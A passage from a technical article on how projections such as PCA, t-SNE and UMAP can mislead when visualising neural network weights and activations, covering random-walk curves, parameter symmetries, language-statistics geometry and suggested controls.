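
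None of the six tests depends on the layout, so shuffling the 3,072 positions at random would not change their results. The tests also don't check the rule that turns a number, which may be negative, into a brightness.

### Length and angle under projection

The vectors (0.3, 0, 0, 0.954) and (0.3, 0, 0, −0.954) both have length 1. In a view of the first three coordinates, both appear as the same arrow, (0.3, 0, 0), although they are 145 degrees apart in four dimensions. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.3² − 0.954² = −0.82, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite.

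The length an arrow keeps in the view limits how wrong its angle can be. If two vectors of length 1 keep lengths a and b, and their drawn arrows meet at an angle θ, then the true cosine is

a b cos θ + h, where h lies between −√((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and +√((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

The term h comes from the axes that the view leaves out. If two arrows coincide on the screen and each keeps 0.9 of its length, their true cosine is at least 0.62. If each keeps only 0.3, the true cosine can be anything from −0.82 to 1, so the pair above is the worst case for arrows shortened that much.

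In a large model, arrows may be far shorter than 0.3. The squares of a unit vector's 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, so for a random direction each square averages 1/4,096. A fixed 3D view shows only three coordinates, so the arrow's typical length is √(3/4,096), or about 0.027, which is nearly invisible. A designer may stretch all the arrows to a standard length, in this case about 37 times, but this removes the only sign of how little of each vector the view shows.

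Stretched arrows can also suggest relationships that do not exist. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are typically within a degree of perpendicular to each other. After projection and stretching, they point in random directions in three dimensions, and half of all pairs appear less than 60 or more than 120 degrees apart. In a scene with 100 random arrows, about 38 of the 4,950 pairs would appear to point within 10 degrees of each other. Drawing random arrows beside the real ones is therefore an easy control, and printing the share of its length that each arrow keeps in projection is even easier.

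Choosing the axes to suit the arrows works better. Any three arrows from the origin span at most three dimensions, so a 3D view can always show one gated neuron's two reading arrows and its writing arrow with their true lengths and angles, but adding a fourth arrow usually requires a fourth dimension.

### Different arrows, same network

Even a lossless drawing of weights can show details that don't affect the network's behaviour. In the toy neuron above, suppose we double the incoming weights to (6, 8) and the bias to −4, and halve the outgoing weights to (1, −3). The activation (1, 1) now gives 6 + 8 − 4 = 10, and the neuron writes 10 × (1, −3) = (10, −30), as before.

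The same holds for every input, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive α. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the general rule that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. The factor α can differ between neurons. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) concludes that any quantity that changes under this rescaling is a property of the chosen parameters, not of the learned function.

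The length of an incoming arrow is one such quantity, and so are the PCA axes of a set of incoming arrows. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 would not change any output, but its incoming arrow would dominate the variance and the first axis would point almost along it. The angle between a neuron's incoming and outgoing arrows and the product of their lengths would stay the same, so they are safer to draw in a ReLU network.

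The exact rule fails for GPT-2, whose activation function is a smooth curve. In a gated neuron, it holds for the reading arrow whose output does not pass through the activation function, and the factor can also be negative. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both this arrow and the writing arrow leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Two gated neurons with opposite writing arrows may therefore behave identically. Neuropulse places its MLP dots by PCA of the outgoing matrix, so their positions depend on the same arbitrary choices.

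The same function can also be drawn with different numbers of arrows. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes two ways to add neurons to a network without changing its function. One is to duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, and the other is to insert a neuron with any incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The first could produce a tight bundle of arrows, and the second a lone arrow in an odd direction. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports very few exact duplicates, so they seem to be rare in practice. The order of the neurons within a layer is also arbitrary in any kind of network.

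### The Grand Tour

Showing many projections can help overcome the limits of a single one, because two arrows that overlap in one view separate in another. In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) revived a 1985 technique that slowly rotates a cloud of points in its full space while projecting it onto the screen, eventually showing every possible view.

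They applied it to small image classifiers with ten outputs, one probability for each class. The screen also shows the ten axes as handles that the user can drag to choose a view. Because the projection is linear and the probabilities add up to 1, an image that the network rates 50% sandal and 50% sneaker lands exactly halfway between those two handles.

With clothing images, most of the confused examples of sandals, sneakers and ankle boots lay along the edges of a triangle, so the network was usually confusing two classes at a time. Pullovers, coats and shirts also filled the inside of their triangle, where the network confused all three. In a network learning to read handwritten digits, the view showed the 1s moving to their corner at epoch 14 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and the 7s at epoch 21. These events were hard to find with t-SNE or UMAP, where all the points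 moved. A chart of the error for each digit also shows them, as Li, Zhao and Scheidegger acknowledge, but only to someone who thinks of splitting the error by digit.

The software uses the trained weights when the tour moves from one layer to the next. If a layer of two numbers multiplies both by −1, it turns the cloud by 180 degrees. But an animation that slides each dot straight to its new place sends them all through the origin, so the cloud appears to collapse and re-form. The software avoids this by splitting each weight matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation (the singular value decomposition). Since the tour rotates the data anyway, the software can ignore both rotations and animate only the stretch.

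This approach suits ten dimensions because a random two-dimensional view typically keeps √(2/10), or about 45 per cent, of an arrow's length. In 4,096 dimensions, such a view keeps only about 2 per cent, so an unguided tour of a language model's residual stream would show very little at any moment. For larger image networks, *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (Li and Scheidegger, 2021) presents a successor that aligns the layers of different networks so that users can compare them.

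### Models small enough to draw whole

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) avoids projection by training networks whose hidden layer has only two or three numbers. The input x is a list of features, most of which are zero at any time. The network compresses x to h = Wx and rebuilds it as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Column i of W is the arrow for feature i.

With five features and two hidden numbers, the result depends on how often the features are active. If they are usually active, the network represents two of them as perpendicular arrows and drops the other three. If they are rarely active, it represents all five, with arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, so an active feature slightly raises its neighbours' outputs, and a slightly negative bias b cancels this. The other two arrows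 are 144 degrees away, so the active feature pushes their outputs below zero, and ReLU sets them to zero. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. In one run with six features and three hidden numbers, the arrows pointed to the corners of an octahedron.

These drawings are unusually trustworthy because the model uses the same matrix W to encode its input and, transposed, to decode it. Doubling the length of one arrow changes WᵀW and therefore the output, so the rescaling problem does not arise. Rotating or reflecting the whole figure leaves the output unchanged, and the researchers aligned their solutions before comparing them.

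Elhage and colleagues also trained many of the smallest networks several times and showed the run with the lowest error, so the figures show the best solutions rather than typical ones. For a network with 400 features and 30 hidden numbers, they calculated what share of a dimension each feature occupies instead of making a drawing. Many features clustered at simple fractions, such as 2/5 for features arranged in a pentagon. They thought some of this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was quite likely specific to their toy model.

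### Comparing arrows by angle

Researchers who study the weights of full-sized models now tend to plot the angles between arrows instead of the arrows. Gerstner and Schütze draw each gated neuron as one dot. The dot's horizontal position is the cosine between the gate and writing arrows, its height is the cosine between the other reading arrow and the writing arrow, and its colour is the cosine between the two reading arrows. These three cosines determine the arrangement of the three arrows, apart from their lengths and mirror images, so the plot loses nothing to projection.

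In all 12 models examined, the typical neuron in the early-middle layers writes partly along the direction it reads, while the typical neuron in the last layers writes partly against it. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons write in a direction whose cosine with a direction they read is above 0.5 or below -0.5. In layers 7 to 11, about half of the neurons do.

Oh and colleagues found a different pattern in the ungated models they trained. In the largest, with 405 million weights, 83 per cent of neurons write against the direction they read, compared with half before training. To test whether the pairing mattered, they randomly reassigned the writing arrows to different neurons 999 times. A score for how closely reading and writing match was higher in every trained model than in any of its shuffled versions. The shuffle doesn't change either set of arrows, so a 3D scene that showed both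 sets without linking the pairs would look the same before and after.

The two results need not conflict, because they concern different kinds of neuron. GPT-2 is also ungated, and *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found that almost all of the model's most frequently active neurons have nearly opposite reading and writing arrows.

A single arrow can still stand for several things. Avrahamy and colleagues search near a neuron's arrow for a direction that strongly affects only a few tokens, set those tokens aside and repeat, running the search 50 times for each arrow. They then ask a language model to describe each direction and write texts that fit the description. At layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, these texts activated the neuron more than neutral texts did for 71 per cent of the directions, compared with 45 to 49 per cent for directions from sparse autoencoders and 25 per cent by chance.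 Removing one direction from the weights selectively weakened the neuron's response to the matching texts. Labelling an arrow with the neuron's top few tokens may therefore describe only one of the neuron's functions.

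## Mathematical results: why PCA turns ordered data into curves

Software can also treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and draw the whole network as a single dot. Training changes the weights slightly at each step, so the dot leaves a path. When researchers project such paths with PCA, they tend to get smooth curves, with most of the variance on the first two axes. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) calculated that PCA produces nearly the same curves from a random walk, which has no stages or destination, so the bends alone are not evidence of stages of learning.

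### Why a random walk looks smooth

A random walk starts at zero and adds a new random vector at every step, so its position after t steps is x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t, where ξ_t is the random step. Suppose that the walk takes n steps in a space of d dimensions, with d much larger than n, and that the squared length of a step averages 1. Every such walk gives almost the same PCA picture, for these reasons:

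1. Random vectors in a very high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The dot product of two different steps is therefore close to 0, and that of a step with itself is close to 1.
2. Each position is the sum of the steps so far, so the dot product of x_s and x_t is about the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. For positions 300 and 700 it is about 300, whatever the random steps were.
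3. The picture depends only on the table of dot products between positions, after centring. Call this table G. Each solution of G u = λ u gives one axis. The variance along the axis is proportional to λ, and the numbers in √λ u are the positions' coordinates on it.
4. The inverse of G (leaving out the constant direction, which centring removes) has 2 along its diagonal, −1 on either side and 0 elsewhere, except at the ends of the walk. So u must satisfy 2u_t − u_{t−1} − u_{t+1} = u_t/λ. Cosine waves do, because cos(a(t − 1)) + cos(a(t + 1)) = 2 cos(a) cos(at), which gives 1/λ = 2(1 − cos a).
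5. The ends of the walk allow only waves with a whole number k of half-cycles, so a = πk/n. For a long walk, λ_k is then close to n²/(π²k²).
6. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the λs add up to about n²/6, and axis k holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

The first three axes hold 61, 15 and 7 per cent of the variance, or 83 per cent together. A 3D view of pure noise can therefore have a reassuringly high explained variance, but only if the noise accumulates from point to point. If the 1,000 points were independent of each other, each axis would hold well under 1 per cent.

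The position after t steps has coordinate √(2λ_k/n) cos(πkt/n) on axis k. The path moves from one end of the first axis to the other without turning back, while on the second axis it crosses to the far side by the middle of the walk and then returns. Plotting any two axes against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point whose two coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. The first two axes give a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, and the first and third give an S-shape.

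Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the paths closely matched these formulas. The steps can follow any distribution with zero mean and finite covariance, as long as they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. The LessWrong forum post *the purposeful drunkard* shows how the effect grows with dimension. A walk in five dimensions looks random, but 250 points in 25 dimensions begin to form an arc, and in 500 dimensions the arc is clean.

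The residual stream is also a running sum, and the formula is nearly the same for short walks. If each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B added a random vector of the same length, a 3D view of the path would still keep 83 per cent of the variance. The first two cosine waves would produce one pattern that develops with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and then fades. According to the LessWrong post, people have interpreted these patterns in plots of real activations as two behaviours.

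Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on neuroscience research, point out that PCA extracts such waves from any data that change slowly over time or space, not just random walks. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which every neuron produces the same bell-shaped signal z(t) with a slightly different delay τ. For short delays, z(t + τ) is approximately z(t) + τz′(t), where z′ is the signal's rate of change, so PCA finds a second axis that follows z′. Plotting z against z′ gives a loop, although there is only one signal.

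### Real training runs

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their random walks with the training runs of two image classifiers, a linear model for small photographs and ResNet-50-v2, which has about 25 million weights. They trained ResNet-50-v2 for 150,000 steps. PCA on 25 million numbers per step was infeasible, so they first projected its weights onto 30,000 random directions.

In the middle of training, ResNet's paths strongly resembled those of a random walk. The main difference was that the first axis held more variance than the formula gives, as happens when a random walk also drifts steadily in one direction. The resemblance weakened towards the end of training. The linear model behaved more like a random walk with a pull back towards a central point, which barely changes the curves if it is weak but destroys them if it is strong.

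The ResNet did learn during training, since the finished network classified 71 per cent of its validation images correctly. But the shape of its training path looked much the same as accumulated noise with a drift, so the shape is poor evidence about what the network learned or when.

Work on training paths now takes this problem into account. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), small transformers learn to solve regression tasks from a few examples. They can learn a general method that also works on new tasks, or a specialised one that relies on memorised training tasks. The researchers varied the number of training tasks, recorded each model's outputs at 2,203 points during training, and ran a single PCA on the outputs of all the models. For intermediate numbers of tasks, the paths bent towards the general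 method and then turned away towards the specialised one.

A random walk also has turning points, and Carroll and colleagues warn that turning points in a PCA plot do not necessarily reflect a meaningful signal. They trust theirs because the models' error on new problems, measured separately, fell and then rose again, reaching its lowest point at the turn. Comparing the models also supports their interpretation, since an artefact common to all the paths would not explain why the bend depends on the number of training problems.

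Carroll and colleagues also found that the curves depended on the choice of checkpoints, the moments when they recorded a model. Evenly spaced checkpoints produced noticeably different curves from checkpoints concentrated early in training. A published training path is therefore hard to interpret without its checkpoint schedule.

### Circles and curves from word counts

Curves can also come from real patterns in text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the ring of months and the curve of years in language models to how often words appear near each other. Their mathematics concerns word embeddings, simple models that learn one fixed vector per word from these counts alone.

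Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j appear close together. The theory uses the quantity

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

M is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they appear together three times that often. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that the PCA coordinates of trained word embeddings come from the table of M values, much as those of the random walk come from G.

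The central assumption is translation symmetry, which means that P_ij = P_i P_j C(distance between i and j) for some function C. For months, how far a pair exceeds chance depends only on the number of months between them, so January and February behave like November and December. Each row of the 12-by-12 table is then the row above it, shifted by one place. The solutions for such a table are always waves, a fact that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also use for long random walks. If m numbers the months from 0 to 11, the coordinates of month m are

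√(2/12) × [√λ₁ cos(2πm/12), √λ₁ sin(2πm/12), √λ₂ cos(4πm/12), √λ₂ sin(4πm/12), …],

where λ_k measures how strongly a wave with k cycles per year appears in the table.

The four seasons are a small enough example to check by hand. Suppose that M is 1 for a season with itself, ½ for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. Then λ₁ = 1 + ½ cos 90° + 0 × cos 180° + ½ cos 270° = 1. For the wave with two cycles per year, λ₂ = 1 − ½ + 0 − ½ = 0. Only the first wave remains, so the seasons form a square in calendar order.

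In real text, M falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between months, which makes the slowest waves the largest. The first two axes therefore show a circle. The third axis adds a wave that rises and falls twice a year, so a 3D view shows a loop bent like the edge of a Pringle crisp.

Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve, and the faster waves give it ripples. The curve for character counts in one language model also has ripples. In embeddings from 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found shapes for months and years that matched the predictions except in overall scale. Activations from Google's language model Gemma 2 2B also had these shapes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles are about the wars that those years break the symmetry.

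Karkada and colleagues then tested whether the ring depends on months appearing near each other. In the abstract, they describe removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but according to the appendix, they edited the table instead, setting every pair of months to the chance level (M = 0). In the resulting 1,000-dimensional embeddings of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, although they left May out of the PCA because "may" is also a common verb.

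This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so two neighbouring months have similar relations to the rest of the vocabulary even if they never appear together. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months in a small table with no information about pairs of months. In a control, the same method did not restore the order with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal.

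### Chords and the night sky

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. It uses groups, which are sets of moves that can be combined and undone, such as shifting every month by the same amount or rotating a sphere. If a group's moves leave all the M values unchanged, the embeddings consist of that group's basic patterns. For shifts around a circle, these patterns are the waves that Karkada and colleagues found.

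For example, Storan and colleagues studied the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. The symmetry consists of transposing every chord by the same interval and a mirror operation that exchanges major and minor chords. It accounts for 82 per cent of the variation in the table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much. The two leading axes show the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. The average cosine between the predicted and actual positions is 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled labels.

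The night sky is the most relevant example for 3D views. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) asked large open models questions such as what lies close to a given object in the sky. They recovered the objects' positions on the celestial sphere from the models' activations, with a median error as low as 12 to 21 degrees, depending on the model.

Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. Their theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. The three that vary most slowly are the x, y and z coordinates of a point on the sphere, so plotting them gives a globe. The next five vary faster and bend the globe into further dimensions, as the twice-yearly wave bends the circle of months, so a single 3D view can show the globe but not the whole shape.

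Even the globe may not appear in an ordinary PCA view. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, the slowest patterns occupy the first four axes instead of three, because the first axis mostly separates stars from constellations. Storan and colleagues had to search these four axes for the three-dimensional view that best matched the true sky, which gave an average cosine of 0.92. Searching for the best match can create agreement by itself, so they repeated the search with the objects' names shuffled, and the average cosine fell to 0.12. Five of the seven models had the predicted sequence of patterns, while the patterns in GPT-OSS-120B were scrambled.

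The evidence that this globe comes from word counts is weaker. Storan and colleagues examined 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which the counts already correlated with the objects' true positions, which favours the result. Embeddings from these four books gave an average cosine of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled names. A general Wikipedia sample with 130 times as much text had almost no correlation, which they attribute to other uses of the same words. Their simulations suggest that the counts would match the model's accuracy with 32 to 64 times as much text as the four books contain.

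### Three claims about one curve

A curve in a 3D view may be an artefact of accumulated noise, it may reflect real similarities in the data, or the model may also use the curve in its computations.

Karkada and colleagues derive the curve of years from similarities that fall off exponentially with distance. A random walk with a pull towards the centre has the same pattern of similarities between its positions, once its statistics stop changing over time. PCA therefore gives both the same kind of curve, so the shape alone can't distinguish the two.

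They differ in how the data arose. Each checkpoint is the previous one plus a small change, so successive checkpoints resemble each other, and the same is true of successive layers. Neither of the vectors for 1900 and 1901 is built from the other. If separate inputs fall into a meaningful order, as the weekdays do in Llama 3.1 8B, accumulated noise is not a plausible explanation. A labelled picture can then support the second claim, provided the prompts do not create the order.

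The right control depends on what the picture shows. For a cloud of separate inputs, researchers can shuffle the labels and measure the agreement again. In Storan and colleagues' analysis of the months, shuffling reduced the average cosine from 0.96 to 0.35. The shuffled value is well above zero because twelve points can easily fit partly by chance, so the 0.96 would be hard to judge without this comparison.

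Shuffling the labels does not help in testing a path, because a random walk would also pass the test. A random walk's positions lie in order along the curve, and shuffling them destroys that order. A comment under *the purposeful drunkard* proposes comparing the variance on each axis with that of the same data after shuffling has broken its correlations. A random walk would pass this test too, because it puts 61 per cent of its variance on one axis and independent points do not.

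For a path, the comparison should be a random walk with the same number of steps and the same step lengths. A stricter version adds the model's own layer updates in a random order. If the curve looks the same afterwards, it says nothing about the order in which the layers act. (When the updates are perpendicular and equally long, the two curves are identical.)

Another check is to run the same prompts through an untrained copy of the model, which has the same architecture but random weights. Any curve that appears in the untrained copy does not depend on training. For example, Gemma 2 2B processes years digit by digit, and Karkada and colleagues found that 1735, 1835 and 1935 produce similar activations because they share their last digits. An untrained copy would probably show some of this similarity too.

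None of these controls tests the third claim. Word embeddings contain the circle of months, but they are only a list of vectors, with no later layers that could use it. A successful probe doesn't test the claim either. Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe can read the year from a few of the slowest waves, but this follows from the word counts whether or not the model uses the result. Even in a long random walk, a straight-line fit to the first coordinate explains 98.6 per cent of the variance in the step number. Testing the third claim requires an intervention that moves activations along the curve.

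## t-SNE and UMAP: distortions and surveys of their use

PCA tends to bend ordered data into curves, whereas t-SNE and UMAP tend to break data into clusters. How t-SNE and UMAP compute a picture determines which of its features carry information about the data.

### From neighbours to dots

t-SNE turns n vectors x into n dots y, in a plane or a 3D scene. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure:

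1. Weigh the neighbours. Each vector x_i gives every other vector x_j a weight proportional to exp(−|x_i − x_j|² / 2σ_i²), scaled so that the weights x_i gives add up to 1.
2. Set the widths. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. The software adjusts σ_i for each point until its weights are as spread out as an even split among that many neighbours.
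3. Average the weights that each pair gives each other, and divide by n. Call the result P_ij.
4. Place the dots, at random or by PCA, and give each pair of dots a weight Q_ij proportional to 1 / (1 + |y_i − y_j|²).
5. Move the dots in small steps to reduce the sum of P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij) over all pairs. Two dots pull together if P_ij is larger than Q_ij, and push apart if it is smaller.

UMAP also adapts its weights to each point's surroundings, but it links each point only to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (Islam and Fleischer, 2025) describes how it then places the dots. For each linked pair, UMAP pulls the two dots together, then picks several other dots at random and pushes one of the pair away from them. These moves shrink to zero by the end of the run.

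In both methods, the software moves the dots using only the neighbour weights, so it cannot restore anything that the weights leave out.

### What the picture leaves out

Suppose a dataset has two clusters, far apart, and one is a copy of the other enlarged ten times. Step 2 makes σ ten times as large in the enlarged cluster, which cancels the enlargement, so the weights inside both clusters are the same. t-SNE will therefore draw them at about the same size, and neither size nor density on the screen shows which cluster was more spread out.

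t-SNE also loses the distance between clusters. A point 10σ away gets a weight proportional to e⁻⁵⁰, and one 20σ away gets a weight proportional to e⁻²⁰⁰. Both are effectively zero, so moving a cluster from 10σ to 20σ away leaves the weights t-SNE uses effectively unchanged. Islam and Fleischer found that the gaps between clusters in UMAP depend mainly on the repulsive force.

Even the sharpness of a cluster depends partly on the procedure. When Islam and Fleischer ran UMAP on images of handwritten digits without shrinking the optimisation steps, the average distance between neighbouring points rose from 0.56 to 1.71 and the clusters became fuzzy, although the data and the neighbour weights were the same.

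A t-SNE picture also cannot show how distinct the clusters are. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters. If 1,000 is added to every squared distance, the distances become about 31.6 within clusters and 31.8 between them, so the clusters are barely distinct. t-SNE still draws the same picture, because the addition multiplies all the weights in step 1 by the same factor, which cancels when the software scales them to add up to 1.

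Bergam and colleagues use this property to prove that for any dataset with clusters, there is an "impostor" dataset with arbitrarily weak clusters and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots, at every perplexity. They built an impostor for real measurements of 2,638 cells, and the t-SNE plots of the two datasets were nearly indistinguishable.

Noise can have the same effect as the added constant, because in a space of thousands of dimensions, adding an independent random vector to each point raises all the squared distances by nearly the same amount. t-SNE can therefore reveal groups that noise has almost hidden, which is useful to someone who only wants to know whether groups exist. Earlier proofs that Bergam and colleagues cite also show that round, sufficiently well-separated clusters will appear as clusters.

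A clustered picture can also come from data with almost no clusters. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the distances by about 1 per cent, and got strikingly different pictures depending on how they changed them. They also destroyed the picture of two real clusters by adding a single point at the centre of the data. In high-dimensional data, such a point is closer to every other point than those points are to each other, so it becomes every other point's nearest neighbour.

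Outliers are unreliable for a related reason. The weights from a point to the others must add up to 1 however remote the point is, so at least one other point always pulls it in. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot draw one dot extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments remote points often ended up inside clusters.

A third output dimension gives the dots more room but does not solve these problems. In an evenly filled ten-dimensional space, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number of points inside by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. On a flat map, doubling the radius gives only four times the area, so points at a moderate distance do not all fit where they belong. This is called crowding, and the formula in step 4 relieves it by allowing such dots to be placed further out. Three dimensions help somewhat, because doubling the radius gives eight times the room. But the software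 computes P without using the number of output dimensions, so the sizes and distances missing from a 2D map are also missing from a 3D one, and the impostor proof applies to both.

### Settings and starting positions

The weekday activations described earlier illustrate the effect of perplexity. The 49 points form seven clusters of seven, one for each answer. At a perplexity of 5, all of a point's neighbours can come from its own cluster. At 30, a common choice, at least 47 per cent of a point's neighbour weight must go to other clusters, however distinct the clusters are, and this pulls the clusters towards each other.

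van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, turn this kind of calculation into a test that needs no picture. Their precision score is the share of a point's weight that goes to points with the same label, so here it could not exceed 53 per cent. Their recall score is the share of same-label points that the point has links to. If both are high and the expected clusters still don't appear, the placing of the dots is at fault. If they are low, the fault lies in the data, the labels or the neighbour settings.

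In *LambdaLens*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how settings and starting positions affect a variant of t-SNE that takes a network of links as its input. To compare two pictures of the same data, they rotated or mirrored one to fit the other as closely as possible, then divided the typical remaining distance between matching dots by the size of the picture. With random starting positions, runs differed by roughly 17 to 27 per cent on this measure.

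To separate the two effects, they started every run on a given network from the same positions and changed only λ, a setting that adjusts the neighbour weights. On Cora, a network of 2,708 papers linked by citations, the pictures for 16 values of λ differed by 85 per cent on average. But on a network of 70,000 handwritten digits, the pictures differed by less than 10 per cent.

The method raises each of a point's neighbour weights to a power, chosen so that the results add up to λ, and then rescales them to add up to 1. If a point has two neighbours with weights 0.8 and 0.2, setting λ to 6.25 makes the power −1, because 1/0.8 + 1/0.2 = 6.25. The rescaled weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so the more distant neighbour pulls harder. Wang and colleagues prove that unequal weights reverse their order whenever λ exceeds the number of neighbours. A single value of λ can therefore reverse the order for points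 with few neighbours and preserve it for the others.

A few runs can be enough to find a good value of λ. On four datasets with known classes, the best score from four values was at least 98.48 per cent of the best score from 16. The score measures how well the picture keeps the classes together, so the search needs labelled data.

### Checks for unstable pictures

In *UMAP*, the paper that introduced the method, McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) acknowledge that its pictures differ from run to run. They attribute this to random choices in searching for neighbours and in placing the dots. They also found UMAP much more stable than t-SNE when they left out part of a large biological dataset.

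In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP on 31 datasets with default settings, up to 1,000 times each. On an artificial dataset of circles, the number of visible clusters changed between runs. On points drawn at random from a single round cloud, the plot barely changed, but it always showed patches of high and low density that were only noise. Repeated runs can therefore reveal that a plot is unstable, but agreement between them doesn't show that the structure is real.

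Nylund and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to the data before each run, aligning the resulting plots and drawing each dot at its median position. Noise of 1 or 5 per cent reduced spurious patches with little loss of quality on average. They also colour each dot by how far it moves between runs.

Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, change the data by leaving points out, adding outliers or adding noise, and each time measure again how well the picture preserves neighbours, distances and clusters. t-SNE scores well on the original data, but its clusters and trajectories can be unstable under small changes, which is a reason for caution with t-SNE paths such as those in *Semantic Pathway*.

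A live viewer may instead use a neural network trained to imitate t-SNE or UMAP, which can place new points immediately. *Local Neighborhood Instability in Parametric Projections* (Dennig and Keim, 2026) tested such networks by adding noise around selected points and found unstable regions that the usual quality measures had missed.

LambdaLens, the UMAP ensembles, and Dennig and Keim's test all use 2D maps. Aligning repeated runs works equally well in 3D, so a 3D viewer could also colour each point by how far it moves between runs.

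### Maps of a language model's activations and features

Ning and colleagues encountered these instabilities when they applied UMAP to LLaMA activations. Some of their six example plots contained a few distant outliers, which squeezed nearly all the other points into a small area. When they fitted UMAP to 100,000 activations, many plots had no outliers, but when they fitted it to 500,000, nearly every plot had extreme ones. They displayed 500,000 points in both cases. They infer that a few unusual activations cause the problem and that the smaller sample is more likely to miss them.

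In one comparison, outliers from two samples lay almost on top of each other in the UMAP plot, but their original vectors had little similarity.

In a map of sparse autoencoder features, each dot represents one feature's vector. If all the vectors have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine. Dividing every cosine by 50 therefore divides every squared distance by 50 and then adds a constant. Neither step changes the map that t-SNE produces.

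Features that clump together on such a map could therefore be near-duplicates, with cosines of 0.9 between them, or unrelated, with cosines of 0.018, about what random directions produce in 4,096 dimensions. t-SNE gives every feature some neighbours, so even unrelated features can appear to belong to a topic. A nearest-neighbour list with cosines from the full space, like the Embedding Projector's, would distinguish these cases.

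### How researchers use projections

Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, studied how scientists outside computing use projections. They analysed the citations in 21,249 papers from 20 subject areas, then read 71 papers closely: 20 in biology, 20 in chemistry, 17 in business and 14 in physics.

PCA was by far the most common method in the 71 papers. Ranked by citations, however, t-SNE was among the top three methods in 18 of the 20 areas and PCA in 16, probably because many people use PCA without citing its original source. Nonlinear methods were more common in biology and chemistry papers, whose datasets had far more numbers per point, averaging 2,186 and 751 compared with 19 in business and 12 in physics. Language-model activations, with thousands of numbers each, are closer to the biology data.

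Of the papers Cashman and colleagues surveyed, 63 had a 2D plot and only nine had a 3D one. None used the interactive analysis that visualisation researchers often build into their tools. In 46 papers, the text compared clusters with each other. Cashman and colleagues often found conclusions based on distances between clusters in projections that do not preserve those distances.

Some papers used a projection to explore the data and then tested the resulting ideas by other means, but more often the projection itself was the test. In one physics paper, researchers measured honey with an electronic sensor and took separate clusters in a PCA plot as confirmation that the sensor could distinguish honey from different flowers. Many biology papers combined exploration and confirmation, first checking that known groups separated and then colouring the same plot by other variables to look for new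 patterns. For confirmation, Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the full data instead, which for activations would be a probe.

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed visualisation research in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. From 312 papers, they kept 136 that used projections to analyse data. t-SNE appeared in 75 and UMAP in 31, and 44 per cent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

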